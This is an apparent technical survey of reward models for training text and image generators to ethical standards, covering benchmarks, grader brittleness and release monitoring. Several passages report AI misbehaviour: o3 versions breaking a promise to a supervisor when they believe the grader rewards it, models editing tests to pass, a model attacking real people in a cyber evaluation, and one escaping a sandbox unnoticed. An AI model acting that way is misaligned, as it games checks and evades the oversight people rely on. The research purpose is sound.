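Retraining a whole reward model after every training step would be too slow, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update only a small part of it in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the generator's hidden states (its internal activations) along with the text.

An added component mixes useful information from the hidden states into the reward model's own representation of the answer. The mix gives more weight to the original representation at first, then increases the weight of the hidden states as training proceeds. After each update to the generator, R2M uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair to train only the added component and the final scoring layer. An extra loss term spreads out the scores when all the answers to a prompt score nearly the same.

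Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with the GRPO algorithm and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which automatically compares chatbot answers. The scores are win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 29.5% |
| Further trained on preference pairs beforehand | 31.5% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 32.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% |

With a different training algorithm, R2M reached 34.5%, but it reached only 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

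R2M uses no new human labels, which saves labelling costs but limits the errors it can correct. If the reward model already scores flattering answers higher, R2M labels the flattering answer in the new pair as "preferred", and the update could strengthen the error. Because R2M reads the current generator's hidden states, training can also raise the score by changing those states. Prasad and colleagues avoided this risk by running their probes on a frozen copy of the generator. Huang and colleagues tested R2M only on dialogue and summarisation, so it is unclear whether it would help with an ethical standard.

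### Generators that follow the grader

These remedies are all meant to make the reward more accurate, but even a perfect reward can't show why a generator earns it. One generator might follow the standard, while another works out what the grader rewards and produces that. Their outputs are identical as long as the grader rewards the standard, so training doesn't favor the first. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking.

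Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy acts as its grader supposedly prefers, the model is reward-seeking. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

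They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In 14 coding tests built on harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions more often chose the option the grader favored. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had reported in March 2026 that explicit reasoning about graders increased during the same run.

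Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late version therefore broke its promise when it believed its developers wanted honesty, and usually kept it when it believed they wanted the task finished. In one transcript, the model wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, then added, "Would grader mark that as a pass?"

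Reward-seeking is a serious problem for an ethical reward because a developer who trains a chatbot not to demean people wants it to behave that way even in private conversations that nobody will score. A reward-seeking chatbot would have no reason to do so unless it believed someone was checking. Further training against bad behaviour might only teach it more about what graders check.

The evidence is still narrow because it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the grader in the documents scored code. Nobody has shown whether training on an ethical reward model has the same effect, or how much of the tendency ordinary safety training would remove. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

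Højmark and colleagues found that rewarding exploits can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. An exploitable error in a reward may therefore do harm beyond the bad outputs it directly produces, because it can also teach the generator to prioritise the grader's preferences.

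## Image and video generators

Image generators can violate ethical standards through what a single image shows or whom a set of images leaves out. Reward models work much as they do for text, but image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps instead of choosing one word at a time. Developers therefore have to use a score on the finished image to train each step.

### How noise becomes a picture

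Most current image and video generators are diffusion or flow models. A flow model learns from real images $x_0$ mixed with random noise $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The mixture is a clean image at $t=0$ and pure noise at $t=1$. The model receives the mixture and the prompt, and learns to predict the direction from image to noise, $v = x_1 - x_0$. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted direction.

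Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway between them its value is 0.2 and $v$ is −1.2, so subtracting half of $v$ gives back 0.8. In practice, many images could have produced the same noisy input, so the model's first predictions are blurry averages of them and it needs dozens of steps. Diffusion models are similar, but they usually predict the noise itself.

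### Training the steps with a final score

DDPO, a method Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The steps count down from $T$ to 0. Each decision is the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, based on the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$. The reward $r(x_0, c)$ comes only at the end, for the final image $x_0$.

Each decision is a random draw from a bell curve around the model's prediction $\mu_\theta$, so its probability is easy to calculate:

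$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the spread of the curve. Training moves each prediction towards the draw that led to the finished image if the image scores well, and away from that draw if the image scores badly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, brought this approach to flow models. These normally have no randomness after the starting noise, so there are no alternative decisions to compare. Liu and colleagues add noise at every step and adjust the prediction so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. They then train with GRPO, which standardises the rewards of all the images for one prompt. If $A^i$ is image $i$'s standardised reward, or advantage, training maximises the average over all images and steps of

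$$\min\bigl(\rho_t^i A^i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A^i\bigr) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^i_{t-1}\mid x^i_t,c)}$$

The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more probable a step has become since the generator made the image. Clipping removes the incentive to change $\rho$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in one update. The last term is the KL penalty. Training used only 10 steps per image, instead of the 40 in normal use, which saved a lot of computing. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%.

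If a detector passes three of four images and flags the fourth, rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag give advantages of 0.58 for each passed image and −1.73 for the flagged one. Every denoising step that produced the flagged image gets −1.73, including steps that affected only the background. *DRM* (2026) addresses this problem by scoring each step separately.

### Gradients and preference pairs

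Reinforcement learning uses only the reward model's score. If the reward model is a neural network that takes pixels as input, developers can also calculate how changing each pixel would raise the score, then pass that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. AlignProp and DRaFT, both from 2023, work this way. This provides much more information than one number per image, but it also steers the generator more directly toward exploiting the reward model's errors. The method can't use an outside moderation service that returns only a verdict.

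Diffusion-DPO adapts direct preference optimisation to images. Calculating an image's exact probability is impractical, so the method adds noise to both images in a preference pair. It then trains the generator so that its denoising improves on the reference model's by more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Safe-DPO applies this method to pairs of safe and unsafe images. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed set of pairs can't cover new kinds of unsafe image that appear as the generator changes.

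### What scores the image

Many image reward models build on CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that point in similar directions when an image matches a text. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how three popular reward models add human preferences. PickScore learned from anonymous users of a web app, who wrote prompts and picked the image they preferred. HPS's annotators ranked images mainly on quality. ImageReward's annotators, the only ones whose instructions mentioned harm, rated each image's match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking it.

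These models also misjudge quality. *Enhancing Reward Models for High quality Image Generation* (2025) found that models built on CLIP and a similar network, BLIP, score richly detailed images too low.

Detectors cover narrower standards. NudeNet locates exposed body parts, while Q16 flags a wider range of inappropriate images, including violent and hateful ones. A developer could discourage likenesses of real people by using a face-recognition model to compare each generated face with reference photographs. This would protect only people whose photographs the developer holds, and it would sometimes penalise a chance resemblance.

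A third kind of reward model takes criteria as input along with the image. In *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria for each pair of images, such as readable text for a poster, and revise them until three annotators in a row wanted no change. The annotators then judged the images on each criterion and overall, which produced 23,378 pairs with 94,572 criteria. The model first learns to propose criteria and then to compare two images under whichever criteria it receives.

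| Model | Accuracy, one criterion | Accuracy, several criteria | Accuracy, overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 51.1% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 57.6% | 65.5% |
| DyCoRM | 69.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% |

The comparison favours DyCoRM, because the test pairs come from the same collection as its training data and HPSv3 was not designed to read criteria. The two did about equally well on four older datasets of overall preferences. Qian and colleagues used DyCoRM to select images, not to train a generator, and most of its criteria concern matters such as composition and lighting. It is an open question whether DyCoRM could judge a criterion such as "the picture does not mock the person's disability".

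### Two experiments with safety rewards

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image generator, on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 ordinary prompts about arranging objects. An ordinary reward for matching the prompt would favour nude images whenever the user asked for them. The researchers therefore calculated a "safe direction" $v$ from the embeddings of safe and unsafe descriptions. For an unsafe prompt with embedding $z_T$, the reward for an image with embedding $z_I$ is

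$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v\rVert}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the highest reward goes to an image that fits a safer version of the request.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains a small controller and leaves the image generator unchanged. Every few denoising steps, the controller sets how strongly to suppress the part of the predicted noise that leads towards unsafe content. A score combining NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service measures how unsafe an image is. The controller earns reward for lowering a fast estimate of this score during generation, and loses some for intervening heavily. It earns more for a final image that is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt. Training used 1,400 ordinary captions and 1,400 unsafe prompts in seven categories, including violence and self-harm.

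The table shows results from Han's and Lee's teams for Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real photographs (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts. The teams used different tests, so scores can be compared only within each experiment.

| | Kumar and colleagues: before | After | Han and Lee: before | After |
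|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe images | 48.9% | 18.1% | 41% | 21% |
| FID | 37.4 | 52.3 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| CLIP score | 0.313 | 0.311 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Kumar and colleagues judged safety with Q16, a test separate from the reward. The improvement extended to violence and self-harm, although the unsafe training prompts were about nudity. NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31. That count includes feet, bellies and armpits, which made up 342 of the original detections and 27 of the remaining ones. Detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 304 to 4.

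FID worsened, rising by 40%. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to their synthetic training images, which differ from the photographs in the test. They may be right, but FID would also rise if the generated images had become less realistic or less varied. GenEval accuracy rose from 42% to 48%, probably partly because some training prompts resembled GenEval's, since training on the nudity prompts alone raised it to only 44%.

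A single measure can be misleading, as two variants show. One, built only on unsafe descriptions, cut NudeNet's count to 15, but Q16 still classified 33.4% of its images as inappropriate. The other only penalised images for matching unsafe prompts. In a separate test, this lowered the average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.02 but worsened FID from 91 to 167. Ruined images contain no nudity, so a model can score well on safety by producing them, much as a language model can by refusing every request.

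Han and Lee's main test may overstate the improvement because it used the same detectors as their reward, but they also report an evaluation with Q16. On ordinary unsafe prompts, their controller only matched SAFREE, which needs no training, at 21% unsafe images, but it kept FID lower (15.8 against 17.1). Removing the rewards given during generation raised the share of unsafe images to 31%, which supports the concern about relying on a single final score. Removing the final reward barely affected safety but worsened FID to 18.4.

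### Fairness across many images

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) treats fairness as a property of the whole distribution of outputs, because a bias such as always showing men when people ask for "a doctor" is visible only across many pictures.

Suppose a developer wants equal numbers of men and women, but the generator currently shows women in 20% of its pictures of doctors and 90% of its pictures of nurses. A reward that scores men and women equally leaves both figures unchanged. Adding a bonus of 0.14 for each picture of a woman, with the weight on the KL penalty (beta) at 0.1, multiplies the odds of a woman by about 4. The generator that maximizes the reward minus this penalty then shows women in 50% of pictures of doctors but 97% of pictures of nurses. Without the penalty, any bonus would push both figures towards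 100%. A score for each image can produce equal numbers only if the developer tunes it to every prompt's starting mix and to the strength of the penalty.

A reward on the batch avoids this by counting first. In *HoloFair* (2026), an image that shows a member of group $k$ gets

$$r_k = \log\frac{N - N_k + \epsilon}{N_k + \epsilon}$$

where $N$ is the number of images for the prompt, $N_k$ is the number that show group $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ten images and a negligible $\epsilon$, the rewards are:

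| Batch | Each picture of a man | Each picture of a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 8 men, 2 women | −1.39 | +1.39 |
| 5 men, 5 women | 0 | 0 |
| 3 men, 7 women | +0.85 | −0.85 |

The same picture of a woman gets a reward in the first batch and a penalty in the third, so training moves the share of women toward half whether it is too low or too high. To aim for a different share $q$, a developer could subtract $\log((1-q)/q)$ from the group's reward. With more than two groups, *HoloFair* subtracts the average reward across groups.

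The method needs a generator that already produces some variety. If all ten images in a batch show men, they get the same reward and GRPO learns nothing from them. A generator that shows women 2% of the time produces an all-male batch 82% of the time.

The earlier *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) bases its reward on the distance between the whole distribution and a uniform mix. A uniform mix is only one possible target, and a poor one for a prompt about a particular historical group. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose an equal mix, national or global statistics, or some other target, then rewrites the prompt for each group without reward training. Rewards on the batch also depend on a classifier that predicts race or gender from appearance, so the generator may learn to exaggerate the features the classifier relies on.

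### Biases that the reward model adds

A preference model can undo such efforts. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted only the starting noise of several generators to raise the reward. With PickScore as the reward model, the share of sexualised images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects, even though the prompts described ordinary scenes such as holding a phone. In a second test, they began with noise that produced people of different races for prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". According to an automatic classifier, raising the HPS score turned 89% of the non-White people White, and raising the ImageReward score did so for 76%.

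Cai, Qiu and colleagues found similar effects when they trained a video generator (*From Preferences to Prejudice*, 2025). Their prompts named an activity and an ethnic group but not a gender, as in "an Indian person is baking". The shares below are calculated from the study's gender scores.

| Reward model used in training | Its own preference | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
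| HPSv2.0 | Men | 96% |
| PickScore | Women, slightly | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, slightly | 61% |
| Trained to prefer women | Women, strongly | 65% |

The first two preferences match the human data. Annotators for HPSv2.0 favoured men in 18 of 26 activities, and PickScore's users favoured women in 11 of 18. The direction of the change was predictable but its size was not, since the strongest preference for women did not produce the most women. Correcting one bias also left another, as the chance that two videos of an unspecified "person" showed different ethnic groups fell from 14% to 10% with HPSv2.1.

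Some biases come from instincts that annotators may not notice. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces, half of which were real photographs. They tended to give higher ranks to the real faces they found more attractive, even when told to judge only image quality. Four of five preference models shared this bias, and generators trained on two of them, through AlignProp and DRaFT, produced more attractive, younger and more female faces. Subtracting the effect of attractiveness from HPSv3's scores cut the correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.09 on one generator's images. Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator with the corrected scores.

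### Typical visual exploits

Loss of variety is the easiest exploit to miss, because each picture can look good by itself. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality held up, but pictures generated from the same prompt became very similar. With a suitable penalty, the model preserved variety and still reached the same reward after longer training. The penalty therefore did more in this experiment than stopping early would have, unlike in Gao and colleagues' work on text.

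Optimizing for a reward model's score can also produce images that ignore the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked a generator for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The reward model should have favoured images that matched the prompt, but it gave higher scores to more attractive faces. A similar failure could remove scars, wrinkles or visible disabilities that a user had asked for.

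A reward model that scores video frames separately, as the image models in Cai and colleagues' experiment did, can also miss harm that appears only in the sequence. A frame of a raised hand and a frame of a person on the floor may each look harmless, while the sequence shows an assault. Training on frame scores does not penalize the generator for producing such a sequence.

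## Testing the reward model and the trained generator

Developers who train a generator on an ethical reward need to check whether the reward model ranks outputs according to the ethical standard, whether the trained generator follows it, and whether the released system causes less harm than the one it replaced. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others, because a reward model can rank nearly every test pair correctly and still contain an error that the generator exploits. Even if the generator passes its tests, it can harm people who use it in ways the testers never tried.

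### Scoring the reward model

The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards refusal. If a refusal is the right answer to 80% of the test prompts, a reward model that always favours refusals scores 80%. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for requests that the standard forbids and requests that it permits. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, included safety pairs of both kinds, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

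*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. The reward model has to pick the right answer out of four, so guessing gets only 25% on most of the 1,865 prompts. The prompts cover factuality, mathematics, precise instructions, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. The table shows some of the leading scores, the first two from reward models and the others from language models used as graders.

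| System | Safety | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 84.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9% | 75.3% |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5% | 76.5% |

Skywork still had the best average across three benchmarks in a comparison in *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026). In the same comparison, a grader that used learned rubrics scored only 72.4% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. Progress on superficial bias has been faster. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an early Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench, while a newer one of the same size, trained on 40 million pairs, scored 93.5%.

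Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for *RewardBench 2* covers 188 systems and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, but the safety section nearly is. A score of 96.9% on its 450 prompts leaves about 14 errors, some of which may be mistakes in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of the safety items. In one, the answer marked correct refuses on copyright grounds to write a *Game of Thrones* script, and a reward model that prefers a harmless piece of fan fiction is marked wrong. Malik and colleagues describe each safety item as one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that strongly favors refusals could score very well.

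A grader's safety score can also fall unnoticed. In *VERA* (2026), updating an 8-billion-parameter grader on general preference data cut its safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 81% to 50%, while its scores on the other five parts of the benchmark improved. Developers need to rerun the safety tests after every update, even one unrelated to safety.

Newer benchmarks extend the method to other uses. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers outputs that mix text and images. But no public benchmark contains a particular developer's standard, so developers also need a private test. People who know the standard can label outputs from the current generator, including pairs that differ only in a feature that matters under the standard, such as whether a joke targets a politician or the politician's disability. The test loses its value if any of these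 pairs enter the training data.

### From benchmark scores to trained generators

A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts how well the trained generator will perform. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 outputs per prompt on seven general tests, none of them about safety. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected outputs, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

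A reward model's score was less closely linked to the generator's quality when the generator was trained with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained generators with 17 reward models and found that low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good generators. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse generators because they were built on a different base model from the generator's or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

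Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top reward models of 2024, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to yield worse generators after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at only 0.37 with the ranking of the generators trained with them, though two alternative benchmarks did worse, at 0.03 and 0.14. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model's vulnerability to exploits mattered more than its RewardBench score. The generator learned to write longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

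In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for some of these failures. They trained the same generator separately with two graders, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the generator trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general tasks while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

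A grader can choose the better reply for an unsound reason. For example, when someone's presentation has gone badly, a grader may rightly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A generator trained on such verdicts would learn to use bullet points. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, and Qwen3-14B for 40%. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to get both the choice and the reason right, its share of unsound reasons fell to 29%, and the generators trained with it improved. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether the grader's matched them, so a reason counted as unsound may sometimes just differ from Gemini's.

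This evidence suggests using benchmarks only to reject weak reward models, although none of it directly concerns ethical standards. A developer can choose among the remaining reward models by briefly training a generator with each and testing the resulting generators.

### Violations and over-refusal

A generator that refuses everything never violates a standard, so tests need both forbidden requests and permitted ones that resemble them. XSTest, a test set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to stop a Python program. WildJailbreak, the source of Qwen's harmful training prompts, also includes harmless requests disguised in the same way as harmful ones, so a generator can't pass by refusing every disguised request. Developers should report the violation rate and the over-refusal rate separately,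 because a single average hides the tradeoff between them.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) shows how misleading a one-sided score can be. It gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance with a harmful request. Models' averages ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But a moderation filter had blocked every prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so their scores reflect the product people use and not the generators behind the filter. To find out whether reward training worked, a developer has to test with the filter off, then again with it on.

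Even a clean result leaves room for many violations. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a generator produces no violations in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true violation rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 tests without a violation, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 violations a day for a chatbot that has a million daily conversations. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes 30,000 tests without a violation.

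The rule assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the grader catches every violation. It also assumes that the tests are independent, so thirty outputs for each of ten prompts provide much less evidence than one output for each of 300 prompts.

### Why the training grader can't be the only judge

Training favours outputs that the grader overrates, so a developer who tests with the same grader counts its mistakes as successes. A second grader can expose these mistakes. For example, one judge's estimate of how often Qwen's hybrid generator was unsafe was seven times the other's. But a second grader trained on similar labels may make the same mistakes as the first, so people who know the standard also need to label a random sample of outputs, including some that neither grader flagged.

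Graders are brittle as well as biased. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 outputs, half of them harmful, in other styles. A person labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched almost perfectly, so the rewriting hadn't changed which outputs were harmful. In a separate test, the researchers added harmless text before and after each original output. The table shows the share of harmful outputs that each safety judge missed.

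| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story | Surrounded by harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the best judge of the original outputs but missed every harmful output in the last column. The samples were small, and the 24-point rise for HarmBench's judge comes from 12 outputs. Still, rewarding friendly openings and helpful closing advice could teach a generator to surround harmful content with harmless text, even if no one intends an attack. Missed violations also weaken the rule of three. If a judge misses 36% of violations, 300 clean results are consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1.6%, rather than the usual 1%.

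Graders can also report violations that aren't there. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 jailbreak-test outputs that one grader had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. These outputs were harder to judge than typical ones because one grader had already flagged them all, but developers who sample thousands of outputs to find violations will collect the same kind of cases.

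If people have measured how often a grader errs, a developer can correct its count. Let $F$ be the share of all outputs that the grader flags and, as with detectors, let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of violations and of acceptable outputs that it flags. The estimated violation rate is then

$$p = \frac{F-f}{t-f}$$

The detector in the earlier example flagged 6.7% of outputs, with $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%, and the formula recovers the true rate of 2%. When violations are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate $f$ can change the estimate a lot. If $f$ were 6%, the true rate would be 0.8%. Developers have to measure $t$ and $f$ on the trained generator's outputs, because both can change during training. When the grader flags few outputs, having people read every flagged output is more reliable than using the formula.

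Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, cite the 24-point rise as a reason to train better judges. They argue that a judge trained on one fixed set of criteria learns to recognise surface signs of safety, such as polite refusals, instead of applying the criteria. They therefore vary the criteria by giving GPT-4.1 a prompt, a response and a human safety label, and having it write criteria that would justify the label. A second judge applies these criteria to the same response, and the researchers discard the criteria if the verdict doesn't match the label.

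The order of training also matters. The judge, built on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trains on only the fixed, human-written criteria for the first two passes through the data. The share of generated criteria then grows by ten percentage points per pass, up to 80%. Lim and colleagues tested the judge on 520 labelled responses about finance, using three sets of criteria, each framed differently.

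| Judge | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.6% | 84.2% | 24.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, no extra training | 85.2% | 91.4% | 6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.0% | 92.3% | 1.4 |
| Fixed criteria only | 91.7% | 93.2% | 1.4 |
| Both kinds mixed from the start | 89.2% | 92.8% | 3.6 |
| Gradual introduction | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.8 |

Gradual introduction worked best, and rewording the criteria barely affected the judge. In one case, a response supplied a nearly complete script for attacking a bank's login system and called it educational. Four general-purpose models accepted that label, but the new judge didn't. Most of the stability, however, came from ordinary training on fixed criteria. The gradual schedule added two points of average accuracy, or about ten responses, in a single training run. Lim and colleagues varied only the wording of the criteria and didn't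 repeat the test with restyled or padded outputs, so it is unclear whether their method fixes the weakness that Eiras and colleagues found.

### When the generator recognises the test

Capable models often notice that they may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

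A model may consider whether it is being tested and still behave the same either way. But a reward-seeking generator would behave best when it expected to be graded. A late version of o3, for example, kept or broke a promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a generator will behave in ordinary use.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They recreated in simulation a cybersecurity evaluation from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where,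 when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by drawing prompts from real conversations, with users' consent and without identifying details. They can also give the generator the same request twice, once in a typical test format and once as an ordinary user might write it, and compare the violation rates. If the rate is much higher for the ordinary version, the results in test format understate the problem.

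### Measuring harm after release

Tests before release can't cover every use. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe oversight as auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. A staged release connects these activities. The developer gives the new version to staff and paid testers, then perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, and expands the release only if measured harm stays within limits set in advance. A fault that appears at the 1% stage reaches a hundredth of the people it would have reached in a full release.

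During the early stages of a release, an A/B test can compare randomly chosen users of the new version with users of the old one. The GPT-4o update passed such a test partly because the test measured whether users liked the answers. A test for an ethical standard needs to measure harm, such as confirmed violations in a random sample of conversations, reports of abuse and refusals of permitted requests. It should also keep each person on the same version for weeks, because some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, don't show in a single conversation.

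Detecting a small increase in a rare harm requires a large test. Suppose the old version of a generator violates the standard in 0.10% of conversations and the new one in 0.15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 78,000 independent conversations in each group. That is too many for people to read, so an automated grader has to screen them, and its error rate can easily exceed the difference of 0.05 percentage points. A test on a few thousand conversations that finds no significant increase provides almost no reassurance.

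An A/B test also misses people who don't use the system, such as a colleague mocked in a cruel joke or a woman depicted in a fake nude image. Developers need to give outsiders a way to report harm and measure the number of reports relative to use. If reports rise from 40 to 60 while conversations double from 10 million to 20 million, the rate has fallen from 4 to 3 per million. A more visible reporting button can raise the count without any change in the system, so developers also need to investigate each serious report and trace it to the standard, the reward, the generator or the filter.

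Automatic monitoring can add to these reports but can't replace them. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for testing agents, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. The model refused to try in 64% of the test runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

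An average violation rate can hide harm concentrated in one group. If 5% of conversations concern a minority religion and 10% of those contain a violation, while only 0.5% of other conversations do, the overall rate is just under 1%. Members of affected groups can find such problems in an audit if they choose the prompts and judge the outputs themselves, because they recognize insults that an outsider would miss. The developer should pay them, give them the same version that the public uses, and publish what it changed in response.

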